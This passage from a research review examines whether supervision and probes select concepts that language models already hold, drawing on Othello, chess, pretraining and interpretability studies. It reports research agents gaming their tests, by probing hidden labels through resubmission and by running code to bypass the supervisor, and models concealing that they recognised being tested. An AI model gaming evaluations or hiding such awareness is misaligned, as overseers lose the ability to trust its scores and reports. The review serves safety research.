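A prompt that names the right concept does not always solve the problem, because a different concept may be more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods and probes trained on easy questions, using political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked about a statement's political leaning, every method's answers matched its leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, nearly all of them still matched its leaning better. On school mathematics, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt endorsed one of the solutions at random. Extra punctuation usually cost less than five points, and a change of tense less than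 two. (The tests did not include fine-tuning.)

Good human labels can help where a model's own judgement is faint. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports results on two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where most reward models scored close to chance. A model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. We can't tell from this whether the labels taught the model something or elicited knowledge that the label-free search had missed.

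### A board described in other terms

A concept can also seem to be missing because researchers are looking for it under the wrong description. In Othello, players place black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones, without seeing a board or the rules. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly, but non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, did well. The network seemed to represent the board in a form that no simple direction could capture.

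Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels and kept the linear probes. These were the best accuracies across the network's layers:

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
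| Linear, on a network with random weights | Mine, yours, empty | 37.0% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* in any proportion, but it can't multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the network represents both perfectly. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself. The linear colour probe could still pick out empty squares, which probably explains much of its 75%.

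Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network used these directions. They flipped a disc in its internal representation by adding the "mine" direction, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Unexpectedly, they also found a direction for discs that had just been flipped.

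A network's size affects whether it uses its representation of the board more than whether that representation can be decoded. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network represented the board linearly and chose legal moves about 95% of the time, but only a four-layer network used the representation to choose its moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and presents its results as more direct evidence that language models can learn the board.

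This case is encouraging for the pointing view because the apparent gap disappeared once researchers tried a better description. But Othello has only a few natural ways to describe a square, and researchers knew the correct state of every board. If a model divided up depression or consent differently than people do, researchers would have many more descriptions to try and no known correct answers to check them against.

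### Chess concepts that people could learn

AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, so its concepts owe nothing to human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the direction *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfied

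v · (activations along the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations along the rejected line)

at every step. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) The hope is that *v* represents the reason for the choice.

Most of these directions were useless for teaching, because they repeated known ideas or applied to just one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried each one on a student, which was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

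Next came a test of novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They tried to rebuild each concept from *k* directions of either kind:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Under 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The test is indirect, since a strong player may understand ideas that seldom appear in games.

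Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and attempted new ones. The scores are the share of puzzles on which they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit 12 puzzles in each test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four players improved, but they all studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group, and practice or easier puzzles in the second test could account for part of the gain. One player found AlphaZero's move for a concept about valuing space over material, then rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Others mentioned the right move in their comments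 but chose a different one.

The concepts the grandmasters did learn were mostly unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, because the weakness this creates makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Grandmasters know each of these ideas, but they also know rules of thumb that steer them away from the combination.

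Teaching people a concept could help with supervision because they can then label examples of it. Schut and colleagues tested whether players could find moves, which isn't quite the same skill as labeling. Their method also depended on some of the best players in the world, and on a game in which a strong program can confirm that an idea works. A new concept in ethics or politics would have no such check, so people might learn it and still not know whether to trust it.

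### Teaching the model first

If the model is missing something, developers can try to supply it before they supervise, sometimes just by training the model on plain statements. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When someone later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model already had the concept of German, and the paraphrases linked it to a new character.

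Marks and colleagues recommend using this effect to improve the assistant's character, by adding stories and articles about admirable AI systems to the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their questions put an AI in a situation where bad behaviour would be useful to it and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one model, about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well in such situations. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

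| Pretraining data | Topics covered by the documents | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never seen the relevant considerations in training. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model may have had only a faint idea of what an AI would do. The added documents may have taught it this more than they corrected a bad tendency.

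The difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the documents in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training). Scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four points. However, the documents didn't protect models against emergent misalignment, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a model would act. The post-training also left out the kind of reinforcement learning that might change a model's character most.

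A smaller experiment shows how easily the effect can wash out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show compassion for animals, using either about 3,000 documents or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents never told the model to care about animals. They described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both models on ordinary examples unrelated to animals, and scored them on 26 questions about animal welfare:

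| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents learned from 27 times as much relevant text, so its early advantage isn't a fair measure of the format. In related tests, models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for people, whom the documents never mentioned. That fits the idea that training strengthened a general concept the models already had.

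One plausible reason the two studies disagree about durability is the amount of text. Even the late version of Tice and colleagues' method used about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic documents, roughly a hundred times as many as the animal study. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point instead to the order of training, since they added documents after post-training.

More data can also make a faint concept easier to separate from others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure how entangled a concept is by its greatest overlap with any other:

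entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each *v* is a unit vector. If the entanglement is 0.8, pushing the activations one unit along the concept's direction also moves them 0.8 units along that of some unrelated concept. In a tiny network with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

Li and colleagues then trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with increasing amounts of 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. Adding more 4chan text made the models more toxic by default and made toxicity easier to probe. Average probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but more of the models' components gave very accurate probes. After being steered away from toxicity, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan were less toxic than those trained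 on clean text alone. Filtering out every example of a bad behaviour may therefore make it harder to steer a model away from that behaviour.

All these experiments strengthened or connected concepts that the models probably had in some form. A cleaner test would remove a concept from pretraining altogether, then compare how many labels the model needs before and after adding documents that explain it. The filtering that Tice and colleagues used would be a good starting point.

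### Whether absence can be detected

A failed probe is the most obvious sign that a concept is missing, but a probe can also fail when the concept is present. Researchers may have chosen the wrong description of the concept, as with Othello, the probe may read the wrong layer, or the network may represent the concept along a curve.

A successful probe is also ambiguous, because the network may not have learned the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two hidden quantities. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 random features. Probing the random Othello network gave no such result, probably because working out a board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model is therefore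 a useful check, and it takes little compute.

Kutluozen and colleagues also propose predicting in reverse, from the concept to the activations, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the concept explains. In networks with 1,024 features, the hidden quantities explained 99% of the variation after training with a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in the random network. This measure works best for concepts that account for much of a model's activity. Honesty, for example, would explain very little of the variation in a language model's activations even if the model represented it perfectly.

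Unstable answers are another possible sign. Developers could train several copies of a model on different sets of labels for the same concept, then compare the copies' answers to new questions. If the copies disagree, the labels have not selected one concept, either because the model has none that fits or because it has several. Agreement is much less informative. Suppose two concepts fit the labels, and each copy has a 95% chance of learning the more salient one. On questions where the concepts differ, two copies will give the same answer about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), even if the more salient concept is the wrong one. When sorting statements by political leaning, almost all the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried agreed in this way.

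Confidence is no better a guide. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middle scores to the opinions. But for every label-free or easy-to-hard method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores. Equal confidence in both would give roughly 50%. In real use there would be no answer key, so these failures could go unnoticed.

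Poor transfer to new cases is better evidence that training selected the wrong thing, though not that the right thing is absent. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple number comparisons, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. It ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one 87% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 67% in the 8-billion one. Contrast-consistent search reached 75% in the smaller model when given a balanced set of commands, so that model had information that the transferred probe missed. Good transfer can also mislead. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes on very wide random networks transferred almost as well as probes on trained ones.

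Counting labels may be a better test than any of these. Developers could teach a model the wanted concept and, for comparison, an arbitrary rule of similar complexity that nobody has written about, then count how many labels it needs to apply each correctly to new kinds of cases. If the two need about the same number, the model probably had no ready-made concept to select. If the wanted concept needs far fewer, the model already had a concept that fits the labels, though it could be a close substitute for the wanted one.

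## What the view implies for research priorities

On the pointing view, fine-tuning a model on chosen labels and fitting a probe to its activations are two ways to select the same concept. Researchers can therefore use each method to check the other. How useful either method is depends on how salient the concept is and whether the model has similar concepts that could be selected instead.

### Using labels and probes to check each other

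Suppose developers have labels for 1,000 easy questions. They could use these labels to fine-tune one copy of a model and to fit a probe to an untouched copy, then compare the two on hard questions that nobody can answer. Wherever the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so researchers would know which questions to investigate first.

Matching answers are harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that each method has a 30% chance of selecting human opinion instead of truth. If the methods fail independently, both select truth 49% of the time and opinion 9% of the time. When they match, the chance that both have selected opinion is 9 / (49 + 9), or about 16%. But if the same thing makes opinion salient to both methods, they will succeed or fail together, and a match leaves the chance at 30%.

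The experiments described earlier suggest that different methods share only some of their failures. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models on weak labels, new probes found correct answers that the models' own outputs missed. On political statements, though, nearly every method followed the same wrong concept.

In 2022 Christiano suggested that methods without labels would mostly be useful for validation. Adding labels should always make a search for truth more likely to work, but if the search performs well only with labels, researchers should probably assume it is overfitting. He was unsure whether to train on labels and check for logical consistency, or train for consistency and check against labels. Burns doubted that researchers would learn much from finding that a label-trained probe was consistent.

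Burns put more weight on methods without labels because they don't depend on people knowing the answers. If such a method works on questions people can check, that is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. The evidence is weaker if superhuman models contain truth-like features that current ones lack, as Burns suspected. Christiano thought the priority was to test whether reporting the truth is the simpler rule for a model to learn.

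One method that Wen and colleagues' automated researchers discovered uses the strong model's activations to choose which weak labels to train on. It scores each label partly by whether a probe trained on other examples can predict it from the activations, and partly by whether examples with similar activations have the same label. Fine-tuning the strong model on the best-scoring half gave a PGR of 0.75. This method should remove random mistakes well, since nothing in the activations predicts them. It protects much less against systematic mistakes, because a labeller's blind spot can be easy to predict if the strong model represents it.

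### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed using a model's concepts more directly. He noted that people often present complicated alignment schemes and add that good interpretability tools would make them work much better. He argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the schemes and "Just Retarget the Search". They would find the concept they want the AI to pursue and the process the AI uses to search for plans, then make that concept the goal of the search.

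This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth did not think the strategy was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expected "user intention" to be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values".

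The strategy requires several things that nobody has yet:

- a reliable way to tell the intended concept from close rivals, including on questions people cannot answer
- a way to write a target in the AI's own concepts when no single concept matches it
- evidence that capable models contain a general search process whose goal can be changed, and a way to locate it
- a way to keep the target in place while training continues and the AI's concepts change.

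Steering gives developers a small part of this, but changing what a model writes doesn't show that they have changed the goal of a search.

Commenters mostly disputed whether such a search exists. One pointed out that a model cannot compare 10^100 plans with only 10^15 operations. Even if it compares a million plans, most of the important work is choosing which ones to consider, and changing the goal may not affect that choice. Another said that if someone wanted the chess engine Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, much of its knowledge about winning would be useless, including its entire table of solved endgames.

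Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. A program solving a maze can ignore the walls at first and use straight-line distance to judge which squares look promising, wherever the exit is. He also pointed to people, who can organise an event one week and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice the next. A search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, so developers would replace only the goal of the outermost search. One critic accepted that a trained system could work this way but still expected search to play a minor role and most of the ability to lie in habits tuned to the training tasks.

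The same critic preferred schemes that still gain something from weak interpretability tools, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Even a crude tool might let one debater show that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting gains nothing from a tool that only partly works. This seems a good reason to treat retargeting as a long-term goal and to judge near-term interpretability research by more modest uses.

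### How the best research depends on the situation

The concept that supervision is meant to point at could be salient with no close rival, present but faint, present with a close rival, or absent from the model in any form people would recognise. The table compares five kinds of research in each of these four situations. The last kind, scalable oversight, helps people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone, for example by having AI systems criticise it. The scores are illustrative guesses, from 0 to 10, at how much an extra year of each kind of research would help. They are low where existing methods already work.

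| Kind of research | Salient, no close rival | Present but faint | Close rival | Absent or alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization from weak labels | 2: ordinary labels already work | 8: better training could bring the concept out | 2: more labels may favour the rival | 1: training selects a substitute |
| Probing and interpretability | 3: confirms what training selected | 5: finds knowledge that answers miss | 7: may separate the two concepts | 2: may reveal that nothing fits |
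| Theory of abstraction | 0: little left to explain | 1: offers no way to strengthen a concept | 3: may predict where the two differ | 6: may show when translation is possible |
| Changes to pretraining data | 1: the concept is already there | 5: more examples make it clearer | 4: text can show where opinion was wrong | 7: can teach a concept people can describe |
| Scalable oversight | 1: people need little help | 3: gives cleaner labels | 7: removes some systematic errors | 6: helps people judge answers directly |

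Weak labels are most valuable when a concept is faint, because they can bring out something the model already has without a similar concept competing with it. When there is a similar concept, weak labels can do harm if the labeller's errors follow a pattern, as in the earlier calculation. Scalable oversight complements weak-to-strong methods, since oversight improves the labels and weak-to-strong methods improve what a model learns from them. Wen and colleagues tuned several existing methods as baselines, and one of them combines the two approaches by training the strong model to write critiques that help its weak supervisor.

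Developers can use pretraining data to shape the concepts that supervision later points at. They could add text in which experts are confidently wrong and later discover their mistake, which would make a model more likely to represent truth and expert opinion separately. They can also teach a concept before they point at it. Model spec midtraining, a May 2026 method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaches models the content of the document describing how they should behave. Anthropic reports that this improves how they generalize from later alignment training.

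To turn the table into a budget, one needs a probability for each situation. Take somebody who thinks the concepts that matter are mostly faint, and gives the four situations probabilities of 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The expected score for work on weak labels is

0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.9

Returns usually diminish as a field grows. If four times the money buys twice the progress, the best plan is to divide the budget in proportion to the squares of the expected scores. These are the results for that person and for two others who are less optimistic, with each share of the budget in brackets:

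| Kind of research | Mostly faint (20/50/20/10) | Mostly close rivals (10/20/50/20) | Mostly absent or alien (10/10/20/60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization from weak labels | 4.9 (30%) | 3.0 (10%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| Probing and interpretability | 4.7 (28%) | 5.2 (29%) | 3.4 (12%) |
| Theory of abstraction | 1.7 (4%) | 2.9 (9%) | 4.3 (20%) |
| Changes to pretraining data | 4.2 (22%) | 4.5 (22%) | 5.6 (33%) |
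| Scalable oversight | 3.7 (17%) | 5.4 (31%) | 5.4 (31%) |

Work on weak labels drops from the largest share of the budget to the smallest as the outlook worsens. Changes to pretraining data get more than a fifth of the budget in every column, so they are a reasonable choice if you don't know which situation is most likely. Other scores would give other budgets. The situation can also differ between concepts. Truth about everyday facts may be close to the first situation, while a concept from science that nobody has done yet may be in the last.

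The calculation leaves out the value of learning whether a concept has a close rival. An experiment that could show this would be worth running before spending 30% of a budget on weak labels. Probing has the further advantage that it can sometimes reveal a rival before training selects it.

### What the interpretability teams have decided

If a sparse autoencoder lists a model's concepts, selecting from its list should be easier than searching the raw activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that the detectors had not seen in training. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also took little compute. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders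 a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in deliberately difficult settings. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

These results count against autoencoders as a tool, but they have more than one explanation. The autoencoders may have identified the models' concepts poorly. Or, as one participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results suggested, they may have captured the models' ontology faithfully, and that ontology may lack the categories people wanted. That would also be a problem for the pointing view. But the linear probes did well on the same task, so the models did represent harmful intent in a form that a few labels could pick out. Another participant thought it unfair to test every task at the same layer, since the best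 layer may vary.

By December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes their move towards problems that directly affect AI safety, with progress measured on test tasks. They recommend first trying prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when these fail.

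Anthropic's team has made a similar change, announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions, which often depends on working out what the model was thinking.

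The new priorities favour tools that read a concept without first explaining the whole network, as the pointing view would suggest. A probe can find only distinctions that researchers know how to label, so Anthropic has also developed a tool that needs no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which the researchers confirmed with other methods.

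The training rewards descriptions that allow the activations to be rebuilt accurately, and doesn't directly reward true or readable ones. A description could therefore be useful to the second copy but mislead a person. The tool also has to put everything into words, so it may be least reliable for concepts that people have no words for. Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text promising enough to use in monitoring, but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

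Some researchers think the larger ambition still deserves support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no last-layer neurons in an early image network made sense to people, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata reports that researchers can also understand most neurons in much larger models. If this holds up, explaining a network's own concepts may be much easier than the two laboratories assumed, and a list of those concepts would help people find rival concepts they had not thought to probe for.

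### Designing tests for automated researchers

AI agents can now do much of the work of inventing and trying out training methods, which makes good tests more valuable. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Their own agents showed how hard this is by exploiting the tests in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out a hidden label by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking how the score changed. On the programming task, some ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong student.

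In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 better-defined problems. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each kind, they could optimise scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

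Two details support the view that the models already had much of what they needed. About 74% of the agents' methods trained a model on text it had written itself, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. In another test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training on examples relevant to alignment, and the score covered only the ten behaviours under study.

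Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. This works only where somebody can write a benchmark. They distinguish their ten problems from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. Automated research is therefore least ready to take on problems like this one, which is central to the pointing view.

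### When nobody can check the answers

The strongest reason not to rely on the pointing view is that developers could be wrong about it without finding out. If the concepts of truth and human opinion predict the same answers to every question people can check, a model could answer all of those questions correctly even though supervision had selected human opinion instead of truth.

Looking inside the model helps more with finding a problem than with ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, though "failure to do so tells us little". Good behaviour can be just as uninformative. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests but had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

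Automating research could make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss the researchers' errors. An agent might find a method that scored perfectly on every available test of honesty but still selected the concept "what the evaluators believe". People would then have a great deal of evidence that the method worked and would be unable to tell that it had failed.

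Forecasting partly avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers when the model gives them, but anyone can check them later. Burns imagined a language model that learned to predict news articles, including future ones, from their publication dates. Researchers could fit a truth probe to settled questions, apply it to forecasts, and wait for the outcomes. If the probe had picked up a feature that tracked expert opinion, it should do about as well as the experts. If it clearly did better, it would have found knowledge that the experts lacked.

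Like computer-checked proofs, forecasts cover only questions that eventually get an answer. They can't confirm that a probe is right about a theft nobody discovers, or about a flaw in a plan that stays hidden until it is too late to act on it. For such questions, developers would have to trust that the concept they tested elsewhere still applies. The less they trust this, the more reason they have to fund oversight that helps people understand the plan itself, and to limit what an AI may do when people can't.
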